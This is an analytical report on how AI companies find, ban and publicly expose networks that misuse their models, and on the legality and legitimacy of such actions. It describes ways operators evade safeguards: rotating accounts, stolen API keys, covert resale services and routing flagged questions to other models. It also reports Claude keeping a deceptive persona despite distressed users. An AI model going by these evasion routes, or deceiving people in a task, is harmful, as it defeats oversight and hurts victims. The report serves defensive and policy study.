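# Private companies that disrupt networks of malicious AI users: legitimacy and oversight

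## What do AI companies do when they find malicious networks?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell access to large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some customers use the models to cheat people, spread covert propaganda or break into computers, and the companies employ investigators to find and stop these customers. A malicious network is a group of accounts that one actor or several cooperating actors use for fraud, deception or attack. Disruption means any step a company takes to stop or hinder such a network, from closing an account to seizing a server.

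A scam network tricks people out of money, typically by contacting strangers, stirring up a strong emotion such as love or fear, and then demanding payment. In an influence operation, people hide who they are while trying to sway opinion or politics. A hacking group breaks into other people's computers to spy, steal data or extort money.

Some people who work for a malicious network are less to blame than others. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a ring in Cambodia whose users kept records of workers' debts and fines and discussed apparent detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the scammers were victims of trafficking. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for.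 A company that correctly identifies a malicious network can therefore still misjudge individual people in it.

### A short history of the public reports

OpenAI began publishing reports on malicious users on 14 February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Working with Microsoft, OpenAI had closed the accounts of five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic released its March 2025 report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), that April and published others in August and November. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September 2026 and covers seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance, biological misuse and distillation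 (training another model on Claude's answers). Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a regular survey of how attackers use Gemini and other companies' models. According to the May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google disables malicious Gemini accounts. The group issued another edition in November. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who were selling illicit access to its AI services.

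Investigators' findings have changed a good deal since 2024. The five groups of that year used OpenAI's models mostly to look up public information, translate texts and fix code, and OpenAI judged that the models gave them little they could not get from tools without AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that in most of the hacking operations it described, AI had carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. If that is right, an attacker who loses access to a model now loses much more labour than one did in 2024.

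These reports are a poor basis for statistics, though. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they are not typical misuse. OpenAI's figure of 40 counts only the networks it reported on, so it doesn't show how many accounts the company closed in total or how many of those closures were mistakes.

### Six kinds of action

A company that finds a malicious network can take six kinds of action. The table lists them in order of reach, meaning how far the company goes beyond its own property.

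| Action | Whose property it touches | Who decides | Is a judge or official involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | The company's own service; the user loses access and perhaps stored work | The company | No |
| Publishing a report | Nobody's directly, though it can damage a reputation | The company | No |
| Sharing indicators with other firms | The services of the firms that receive them | The company chooses what to send; each recipient chooses how to respond | No |
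| Referral to authorities | The user's data at first; possibly the user's belongings and liberty later | The company chooses whether to send; the authority chooses what to do | An official, and a judge if the law requires a warrant or a trial |
| Suing to seize infrastructure | Internet names and servers that the network relies on, often at outside hosting firms | A judge, at the company's request | Yes, before the seizure |
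| Entering computers that belong to others | The attacker's machines, or those of bystanders | The company | No, if it acts on its own |

A company bans a user by suspending or terminating their account. The ban enforces a contract, because users accept terms that prohibit fraud and hacking. Anthropic's page *Threat Intelligence* describes a routine in which investigators detect suspicious activity, study it, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve the company's safeguards and share them with governments, partner organisations and the public when relevant. The page lists only the ban under the heading "Disrupt", while this report uses the word more broadly.

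Published reports also include attribution, a judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an activity. Companies vary in how far they take it. Some reports give only a code name, such as Forest Blizzard for the Russian group of 2024, while others name a real organisation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) identified the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel, as the body that a cluster of Russian accounts was promoting. OpenAI added that a handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, and that it could not determine how they were connected with the operators in Russia. Some readers will miss the distinction between these people and the operators. A person whom a report wrongly associates with a foreign propaganda campaign may suffer more than someone who loses a chatbot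 account, and a later correction will not reach everyone who saw the original.

Indicators are technical traces, such as addresses, domains and file signatures, that others can use to recognise the same actor. Firms exchange them because malicious networks operate across many services. The Cambodian investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, also signed a formal agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The threats covered are attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. An ordinary romance scam seems to fall outside that definition, so firms presumably share leads about such scams through other contacts.

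A company that receives an indicator is free to ignore it. But it may have little information with which to check a competitor's judgement, so an innocent person can lose several accounts at once because of one company's mistake.

In a referral, a company passes information about a user to police or another authority. OpenAI wrote in the Cambodian case that it had shared indicators with "relevant authorities", which it did not name. Anthropic reported sharing intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Police can search a home or arrest someone, which no AI company can do, and they must answer to courts and legislatures in ways that a company need not. But the company usually decides in private whether to refer a user, and the user may not learn of the referral for months, if ever.

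A company needs a court order to take down infrastructure outside its own service. A takedown is the seizure, blocking or redirection of servers or domain names that a malicious network relies on. Microsoft used one against Storm-2139, its label for a group that had exploited stolen customer credentials to resell access to AI image generation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that a federal court in Virginia issued orders under which the company seized a website central to the scheme. A spokesperson explained in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* that the seizure allowed Microsoft to redirect the site's traffic to its own server and study it. Courts often grant the first order in such a case ex parte (after hearing only the party that asks for it), because a warning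 would give the suspects time to move their servers.

Government lawyers sometimes file their own lawsuits alongside a company's. In an action against a Russian hacking group, Microsoft and a partner organisation sued to seize 66 domains while the US Department of Justice filed its own action for another 41, according to Crowell & Moring, the law firm that represented Microsoft.

The last kind of action requires neither a court nor anyone else's cooperation: a company's engineers could break into the computers an attack comes from and delete stolen files or disable the attacker's tools. Without the owner's permission, this is ordinarily a crime in the United States and many other countries, whatever the motive. Attackers also tend to work through hijacked machines, so the computer may belong to a hospital or small business that is unaware of the attack. Anthropic's routine does not include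 such break-ins.

Actions with greater reach do not necessarily cause more harm. Seizing a domain that served only criminals may hurt nobody else, while a mistaken referral, which the table lists two rows above a break-in, could lead to an arrest.

### Lawful, legitimate, effective

The legality, legitimacy and effectiveness of a company's action against a network are separate matters. Legality depends on statutes, contracts and court orders. Power is legitimate when those subject to it have good reason to accept it. Effectiveness depends on what happens to the network afterwards.

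A company might close the account of a translator who has done nothing wrong and refuse to say why. Its contract may well allow that, but the translator has no good reason to accept the decision. Conversely, engineers who broke into a criminal gang's server and wiped the data it had stolen would be acting illegally, but they might do some good, and the victims might thank them.

Other steps are lawful and raise few objections but have little effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, linked by the company to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway, as part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and other AI models running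 on the operators' own machines. The reports gave investigators a view of the wider effort that they would otherwise have lacked. OpenAI banned the account, which denied the operators one tool, but there is little reason to think that the ban stopped the campaign.

Much malicious use of AI looks ordinary. OpenAI acknowledges that "a meaningful share of threat activity" consists of requests that could be either harmless or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website. Its investigators therefore look at patterns of behaviour over time instead of single exchanges. This is sensible and probably the only workable method, but it relies on inference, so it will sometimes produce false positives, in which a company wrongly treats a legitimate user or system as malicious.

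### Why due process usually stops at the company's door

Legal systems have long used due process to reduce the risk of penalizing the wrong person. It entitles people to notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial review before or after a harmful decision. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal and state governments to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process. Courts read these clauses as limits on government, so someone whom OpenAI bans generally cannot invoke them, unlike someone whose licence a state agency revokes. Human-rights treaties also primarily bind states.

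One reason to draw the line there is that a government can imprison people and take their property by force, and nobody within its borders can opt out of its authority. A company that closes an account only withdraws its own service, and the customer can turn to a competitor. Another reason is that the company is free to choose whom it does business with.

That reasoning fits a single ban by one of several competing firms fairly well. It fits less well when companies share indicators, because competitors may then turn the same customer away, or when they refer a case to law enforcement, because a referral can lead to the coercion that due process exists to restrain. Constitutional limits may also apply to a company that acts on a government's orders, and legislators can pass ordinary statutes that require companies to give notice and allow appeals.

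Other private firms faced these problems before AI companies did, and three older practices offer a comparison. Social media companies have removed networks of fake accounts for years, and many let users appeal. In botnet takedowns, companies obtain court orders to cut criminals off from a botnet, a large group of infected computers that one operator controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Hacking back means responding to an attack by entering or damaging the attacker's computers without the owner's permission. Some security professionals and politicians have advocated it for years, although the law mostly forbids it.

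## How does a company find a malicious network and shut it out?

A company can ban a user without anyone else's agreement, so the fairness of a ban depends heavily on the investigation behind it. Anthropic says its leads come from detection software, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and publicly available material. Its outline of the process omits who approves a ban and how strong the evidence must be. Companies write and publish their own case reports, which provide some of these details.

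### Finding the first account

Many investigations start with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as harmless and suspicious. The company decides what the classifier looks for and how sensitive to make it, and the software screens far more messages than people could read. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. The classifier had stopped every related exchange, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, and staff decided to look further. They found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

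Classifiers do worse when each message looks innocent. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as thousands of people on its dating apps. Its instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to what they believed was a person. Anthropic had similar trouble with a Russian procurement manager who sought goods for defence customers through intermediaries, because each request was for something mundane, a price quote or a tender document.

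Tips from outside the company can expose activity that classifiers miss. Meta gave OpenAI the lead to a Russian operation that planted articles about African politics. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about people in Kenya who had returned to its service after earlier enforcement, and Anthropic found an account that was mass-producing political posts there. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to propaganda made for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic says the project's reporting both prompted its review and independently confirmed who was involved. The confirmation is weaker than it sounds because it came from the same source as the lead.

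Companies also search without a specific lead. Anthropic reviewed a month of use linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were normal civilian work, though some could also have served military purposes. Searching by institution puts many people under review because of where they work.

### Reading the conversations

After software or a tip flags an account, investigators study what its user asked for. According to Anthropic, the people running three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location when they registered, but repeatedly named their cities, employers and roles in conversation. An AI company may see an influence operation's plan, drafts and staff rules weeks before the posts appear, which is usually when a social media company first sees the operation. However, the AI company loses sight of the operation once the material leaves its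 service.

This access is also intrusive, because investigators read what people wrote in private, and some of it concerns victims or bystanders. Anthropic argues that to offer advanced biology capabilities safely, companies must retain some data and check who their users are. That may well be right, but honest scientists would also have to give up some privacy.

Intent is harder to establish than activity. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts, probably in China, that had drafted emails from a Hong Kong consultancy inviting US state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. One user also asked for help installing face-swapping software. OpenAI acknowledged that some requests looked like plausible recruitment messages or ordinary software questions, but it concluded that the fake corporate identity and the interest in geopolitics indicated a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment".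 It could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails. A possible intention is a low standard of proof, which may be enough to close a chatbot account but would be weak support for a police referral.

Companies often have a rule that is easier to enforce than a ban on malicious use. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases meant any harm. It banned two of them, who were working on venoms and toxins, for using Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. A user's location is much easier to prove than their purpose. As a result, a company can publish a case under a heading, here "biological misuse", that is much more serious than the violation for which it closed the account.

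### Linking accounts to one another

Malicious networks rarely rely on one account, so investigators look for payment details, devices and connections, hours of activity, or text that several accounts share. Anthropic traced about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms to a single customer because they all ran on the same hosting deployment. The sites had also published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, which made coincidence an unlikely explanation.

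Other links are weaker. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in the People's Republic of China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Users in both wrote their prompts in the simplified characters standard in mainland China and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location, but so do a very large number of innocent people. As stronger evidence, OpenAI found the clusters' text and images on X, posted by accounts that looked fake. A second group spread false claims of a ChatGPT data leak. This group and some of the first X accounts had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. One account had also shared images used by an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI judged this overlap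 insufficient to prove a connection.

On a large service, many users will share even a rare trait. If a service has 100 million users and one in 10,000 has a certain trait, 10,000 users have it. Investigators therefore need several independent traits to link accounts to one network. Language, location and working hours are not independent, because people in the same country tend to share all three.

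An account can be correctly linked to a malicious network without having been misused. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, Anthropic defines disruption as banning every account it could link to the actor, so it presumably banned those eight too. This makes sense, because otherwise the team could have continued from another account, but any colleague who knew nothing about the drones would also have lost access.

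Stolen credentials can mislead an investigator more seriously. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Criminals steal these keys and run attacks with them, and Anthropic warns that the activity then appears to come from the key's owner. A company that investigated no further than the name on the account would ban the victim of the theft.

### Checking the findings outside the service

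Investigators can check some of what they have read against public material. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, had generated seven posts from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each under a different account. The match is strong evidence that the ChatGPT user supplied the text, although OpenAI could not confirm how it reached the people who posted it. The comparison also gave a rough measure of AI's contribution. One post drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another drew 57 on an account with 827, so the size of the audience probably mattered far more than the writing.

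Checking public posts can also show that a malicious user's claims are exaggerated. In the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, which went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, the user boasted of new hashtags in a status report. OpenAI found one of the hashtags online, but the posts typically had no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on one art-sharing site had reached at most 108 people. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of it. Still, staff who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, and an investigator who relied on their reports alone would overestimate the threat.

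### The ban and the new detectors

At the end of an investigation, the company closes the accounts and sometimes bars the whole organisation behind them. Some bans don't require an investigator to read anything. Anthropic's systems can require proof of identity when they detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. The published case studies come from investigations, which are slower and more careful, so they are a poor guide to the evidence behind an automatic ban.

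Banning an account early limits the harm, but waiting lets investigators learn more. The user who planned the campaign in Japan first asked for help in mid-October 2025. OpenAI's model refused, but the account was still open at the end of the month, when the user returned with the revealing status report. OpenAI has not said whether it was already watching the account by then.

After a ban, engineers turn what the investigators learned into new detectors. Anthropic did this in the Kenyan case, where one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts and asked for them to look like spontaneous public opinion. The same person had used an identical template to advertise retail brands, so a detector built on this pattern will need to distinguish covert political campaigns from a marketing agency's routine work. If an investigator makes a mistake, a detector based on it can go on flagging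 similar users after the case is closed.

### A romance scam from beginning to end

OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a case in which the company could observe most of a criminal business from the inside. It banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that were running a romance scam on men in Indonesia, very likely from Cambodia, and named the operation Date Bait. (The Cambodian ring that kept records of workers' debts comes from a different OpenAI report.)

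The scammers first used ChatGPT to write ads for a fake dating and escort service, Klub Romantis. They paid to run the ads on social media, targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

There, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both took part in the conversations. The receptionist sent increasingly romantic and sexual messages, and soon invited the man to join a dating platform called LoveCode or SexAction. He saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-written announcements about prizes other clients had supposedly won. A "mentor" then took over and pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. He might have to buy a VIP card, pay to support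 his chosen woman in a competition, or put down a deposit for a hotel.

The scammers called the last stage the "kill". They invented fees, such as a verification deposit, to extract one larger payment. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was about $1,200.) Once a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers apparently blocked him and marked the case as closed.

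The scammers also used ChatGPT for back-office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed the accounts and explained how to connect their software to OpenAI's API. It also produced daily reports that listed each target with an estimate of how much the scammers could take from him at the end. Occasionally, workers described themselves as scammers, as one did when stating an occupation to get tax advice.

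This is very strong evidence of fraud. The accounts contained the advertisements, scripts, demands for money and ledger, and it is hard to think of an innocent business that would produce all four.

The evidence of the scam's scale is much weaker. OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. The company could not verify either figure, yet its case study opens by describing a scam that was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". That number is best treated as a guess, because a target who is still chatting with a fake receptionist has not lost any money yet, and scam workers may inflate their results for their supervisors, as propagandists do.

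OpenAI could not follow the money through banks and digital wallets, and it saw the Telegram conversations only where its own models had written the messages or workers had pasted them in. The case study omits the number of accounts, the dates of the scam's start and the ban, and how the investigation began. The scammers' reports identified individual victims, but the case study does not mention any attempt to warn them.

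The ban stopped the scammers from using OpenAI's models to write copy, translate and keep their books, but they still had their Telegram accounts and their means of collecting payment. OpenAI judged that the targeted ads had been a key driver of engagement, so the social media company that sold them may have been better placed to stop the scam. The banks that handled the transfers may have been better placed too.

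Anthropic could measure its dating-app case more precisely because Claude was holding the conversations. Over two weeks in April 2026, it counted more than 4,700 AI characters, at least 25,000 people who talked with them and about 2.36 million messages. It did not publish an estimate of how much those people had lost. The studio also used real people, roughly one for every three AI characters, and paid them for things Claude could not do, such as live video calls. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

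### What 832 banned accounts can show

Individual cases cannot show what malicious users do in general. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, written for Anthropic by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts, and human investigators found others. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the 832 as only a subset of the accounts it banned in that period. Guru, Moix and Klein chose them because they had enough detail about each account to analyse the techniques used.

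Guru and colleagues extracted the attack techniques from a summary of each account's observed activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware and similar offensive tools. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

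Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Conventional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero. The researchers chose addition because they wanted to notice cases in which one component is missing. In their example, an inexperienced user who means no harm gets a coding tool to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give this user a score of zero, but the company would want to know about the exploit. A high score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not guilt or the probability that an attack will succeed.

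The share of accounts with a score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, and some details support them. Use of AI to search for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers a way in, fell by 8.6%. Skill also seems to matter less than one might expect, since according to Anthropic the least skilled users in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

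The paper concedes that better detection may account for part of the rise. In principle, it could account for nearly all of it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1,000 malicious accounts are active in each half of the year and that 330 of them are dangerous. In the first half, the company catches 50% of both the dangerous accounts and the others, so dangerous accounts make up 33% of its bans. In the second half, it concentrates on serious threats and catches 80% of the dangerous accounts but only 30% of the others. It bans 264 dangerous accounts and 201 others, so the dangerous share rises to 57% even though the attackers have not changed.

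The risk score in the real study draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change to the classifiers could alter both which accounts the company catches and how it scores them. Selecting for detail may also favour users who were active enough to leave a long record.

For the same reasons, researchers cannot use the sample to estimate how common misuse is. It excludes legitimate users, malicious users who escaped notice, and banned accounts with too little detail. Researchers would need to draw a random sample from all accounts and have people examine it. The 67.3% is a share of well-documented banned accounts, not of all hackers or all Claude users. The data also cannot support the paper's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, though that may be plausible on other grounds. Even the number of "actors" is uncertain, because one person can run many accounts.

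Guru and colleagues report that the study led Anthropic to expand its detectors to cover the techniques with the highest risk scores. Security professionals also use some of these techniques in their normal work, so the company runs a verification programme that lets them continue the riskier work. Professionals who have not joined the programme may have legitimate requests blocked.

### Do bans last?

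Some operations appear to have run for weeks before Anthropic removed them, though the company's September 2026 report gives no average. A French-speaking activist hacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

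Some operations apparently lasted longer. A former editor of a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to produce articles, amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban seems to have come at least two months after the vote. Anthropic says it stopped the network of 70 fake news sites early, before it could build a genuine audience, though by then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles.

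In one ShinyHunters case, hackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban weeks later cannot help that victim, but it may protect others.

The evidence on what happens after a ban is patchy and not very encouraging. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the service that gave virologists covert access and worked with partners to take down the networks it relied on. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the service from new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published its report. In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic said it expected him to try again. When Anthropic banned thousands of fraudulent accounts that it said Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to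 a second pool of accounts.

Banned users can also switch to another provider. The virologists' service began sending biology questions to more permissive models, and its developers wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Other operations used several providers from the start. The Russian operation in Africa combined ChatGPT with Google's Gemini, and the dating-app studio assigned different jobs to models from different companies. One company's ban interrupts only part of such an operation unless the others also act, so Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other developers.

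No provider can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it to their own machines. The Chinese influence effort that OpenAI described in February used two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system, which monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards, ran on local models. Anthropic acknowledged that its ban had stopped the consultant's engineering work but had not affected the system in use.

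These examples do not prove that bans usually fail, because a company learns only about the operators who return and get caught again. It cannot tell whether the others gave up or returned unnoticed, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the examples suggest.

The companies argue that even temporary bans are worthwhile because they make misuse harder. Some evidence supports this. People who could use a free model go to considerable trouble to reach Claude or ChatGPT. The two Chinese clusters that campaigned against American technology policy relied on an American model, and OpenAI could not determine why. They would have had little reason to use it if local substitutes had been as good and as convenient, so losing access probably hindered them somewhat. The trade in stolen API keys also supports the companies' argument, since nobody would buy stolen access if legitimate access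 were easy to keep.

The malicious user does not bear the whole expense of a ban. When someone loses an account and continues on a stolen API key, the key's owner pays for the usage and may come under suspicion. Nobody has published an estimate of how much a ban adds to a network's expenses, or how much of that falls on other people.

The companies' second claim, that investigations yield useful intelligence, has better evidence. Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters thefts and worked with them to limit the damage. It also gave authorities information about an Iranian user who was compiling the positions of US naval forces. But investigators collect most of this intelligence before the ban, which cuts off the source. If the user moves to a model on a private computer, no company will see how they use it.

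Two figures would help show how well bans work: the median time from an operator's first violation to the ban, and the share of banned operators whom investigators find again within, say, 90 days. The second figure would miss operators who return undetected, but a company could compare it from year to year to see whether its new detectors were helping.

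## What gives a private company the right to do this?

A company that bans someone on evidence the person never sees needs a justification beyond its power to do so. Companies can offer four: the user agreed to the rules, the company owns the service, whoever supplies a tool should prevent its abuse, and nobody else can see the misuse. All four have some merit, but they justify banning a user much better than they justify publicly accusing one.

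### The user agreed to the rules

In February 2021 Twitter permanently suspended Rogan O'Handley, a lawyer and political commentator who had repeatedly suggested that fraud had tainted the 2020 presidential election. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, said that Twitter's right to suspend him came from the user agreement he had accepted, so Twitter needed no power from the state.

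AI companies rely on similar agreements. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists the documents a user can violate: the usage policy, the consumer or commercial terms, and the policy on supported regions. Penalties range from a warning to termination. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, far more than investigators could have examined one by one.

Users can't negotiate these terms, however, and if they dislike a clause, they can only go without the service. The legal scholar Nicolas Suzor reviewed the contracts of 15 large social media platforms in *The responsibilities of platforms* and found that every one gave the owner "broad, unfettered discretion". Defenders of the companies can reply that people accept terms they can't negotiate whenever they park a car or board a plane, and that almost every honest user would have chosen a rule against fraud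 anyway.

Users' agreement to the terms of service is a good justification for a rule against scams, but it does less to justify the company's discretion in enforcing that rule. Someone who agrees not to run scams has not, in any meaningful sense, agreed to let the company decide on undisclosed evidence that they ran one.

A contract also binds only the people who enter it. The people in Israel who may have represented the International Burke Institute might never have opened a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI can't rely on their consent to justify a report that links the institute to a Russian operation.

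### The service belongs to the company

Few people would say that a company must keep serving thieves who use stolen API keys, even though the thieves never accepted its terms. The company's right to refuse them rests on property, since it controls the service and may decline to let people use it, much as a shopkeeper may turn away a customer.

The right to refuse service has never been absolute. English common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve anyone who came, partly because a traveller often had nowhere else to go. A person who loses access to a leading AI model may likewise have few good substitutes, especially if the company shares its suspicions with competitors.

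If a ban hurts a propagandist because other models are worse, it also hurts a mistakenly banned user whose work is equally demanding. Companies can answer that free and rival models are good enough for most work, which is probably true for a translator or a student. But that answer conflicts with their argument that bans work because malicious users struggle to replace what they have lost.

A company may publish what it thinks of a customer because it has the same freedom of speech as everyone else, within the limits of defamation law. Owning its servers lets it decide who uses them, but has little bearing on what it may publish.

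### Whoever supplies a tool should prevent its abuse

Many people think the supplier of a dangerous tool bears some responsibility for how others use it. But people don't expect a pen manufacturer to read its customers' letters, and a company that accepts a duty to prevent all abuse has a reason to read everything its users write.

Unlike the pen manufacturer, an AI company keeps operating its tool after the sale. In the dating-app case, Claude was writing the messages. Once Anthropic knew this, continuing the service would have made it part of the deception. This argument depends on knowledge, so it gives a company a strong reason to stop a fraud it has discovered, but a weaker one to search the conversations of people it has no reason to suspect. The argument is also much weaker once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

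Responsibility is a stronger reason to stop a wrongdoer than to expose one. A bar owner who discovers that a customer is selling stolen phones should throw him out and may call the police, but does not have to post his photograph on the door. The owner should, however, warn anyone about to buy one of the phones. Similarly, an AI company that can identify people a scammer is still defrauding has a reason to warn them as well as close the scammer's account.

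### Nobody else can see the misuse

An AI company may be the first to see an operation's plans, and police cannot act on what they don't know about. But knowing about the plans does not give the company authority. A person who watches the street from a window all day may know more about local burglaries than the police and still have no right to sentence the burglars. If only the company can see the evidence, outsiders also cannot easily check its conclusions.

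The best defense of a company's right to act is urgency. A bystander may grab a thief's arm without official authority because the thief would otherwise get away. On this reasoning, a company may take a quick, reversible first step, such as suspending an account, but should then let someone more impartial review the evidence if the consequences are serious.

The claim that only the company can see the misuse is also partly wrong. A lead from Meta exposed the Russian operation in Africa, and banks can trace a scam's payments.

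### Consent, procedure and results

In these four arguments, the company is a private party looking after its own affairs. But it also writes the rules, searches for violations, judges the evidence and carries out the penalty, jobs that a constitutional state divides among several bodies. In *The New Governors*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2017) drew attention to how social media companies exercise this kind of power, which she found "largely opaque". An AI company lacks a government's coercive powers, but political theorists' work on when people have good reason to accept power over them is still useful here.

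The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of argument for legitimacy. Input-oriented arguments concern participation by the people, including through elected representatives, while output-oriented arguments concern how effectively those in power serve them. Vivien Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput", the quality of the governing process between input and output. She judges it by whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

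Both were writing about the European Union, but their distinctions yield three questions about a company's action:

- Did the people it affects accept the rule, or have some say in it, directly or through a legislature?
- Did the company decide carefully and openly, and can anyone hold it to account?
- Did the action leave people better off, counting victims, bystanders and anyone wrongly accused as well as the company?

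A company with a weak claim to consent can sometimes gain legitimacy from legislatures and courts. When it bans fraud, it enforces a rule that elected legislatures have also adopted, and when it asks a court for a seizure order, it submits its evidence to a judge.

Good results cannot always make up for poor procedure. Schmidt warns that incompetent or biased practices also cast doubt on input and output legitimacy. This is a practical problem for AI companies because the public learns about the results of bans mainly from the companies that imposed them. If a company's investigation was careless, its account of how much harm the ban prevented is unreliable.

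Scharpf also treats legitimacy as relational, in that exercising power requires stronger arguments when people's vital interests are at stake. The same evidence could therefore justify a company in closing a hobbyist's account but not in calling that person a foreign agent.

In *Digital constitutionalism*, Suzor (2016) offers a more detailed test for private rule-makers, based on whether their governance is consensual, transparent, equally applied and relatively stable, fairly enforced, and respectful of human rights. He argues that these values are "alien" to the contract law that governs platforms and their users. A company can therefore fully comply with its contract and still fail most of the test.

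AI companies would get mixed marks for legitimacy. They publish their rules but seldom the full evidence in a case. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, which makes the process fairer. Its review of use linked to institutions in hostile states treated users less equally. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but a user who asked the same questions would not have been reviewed if their employer was not on the list.

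In *Lawless*, Suzor says the legitimacy of technology companies depends on how much society expects of them, and he considers those expectations still unsettled. Taken literally, this would make it too easy for a company to count as legitimate if the public expected little of it or had not been paying attention. A safer test is what people would have good reason to accept if they understood how the company makes its decisions.

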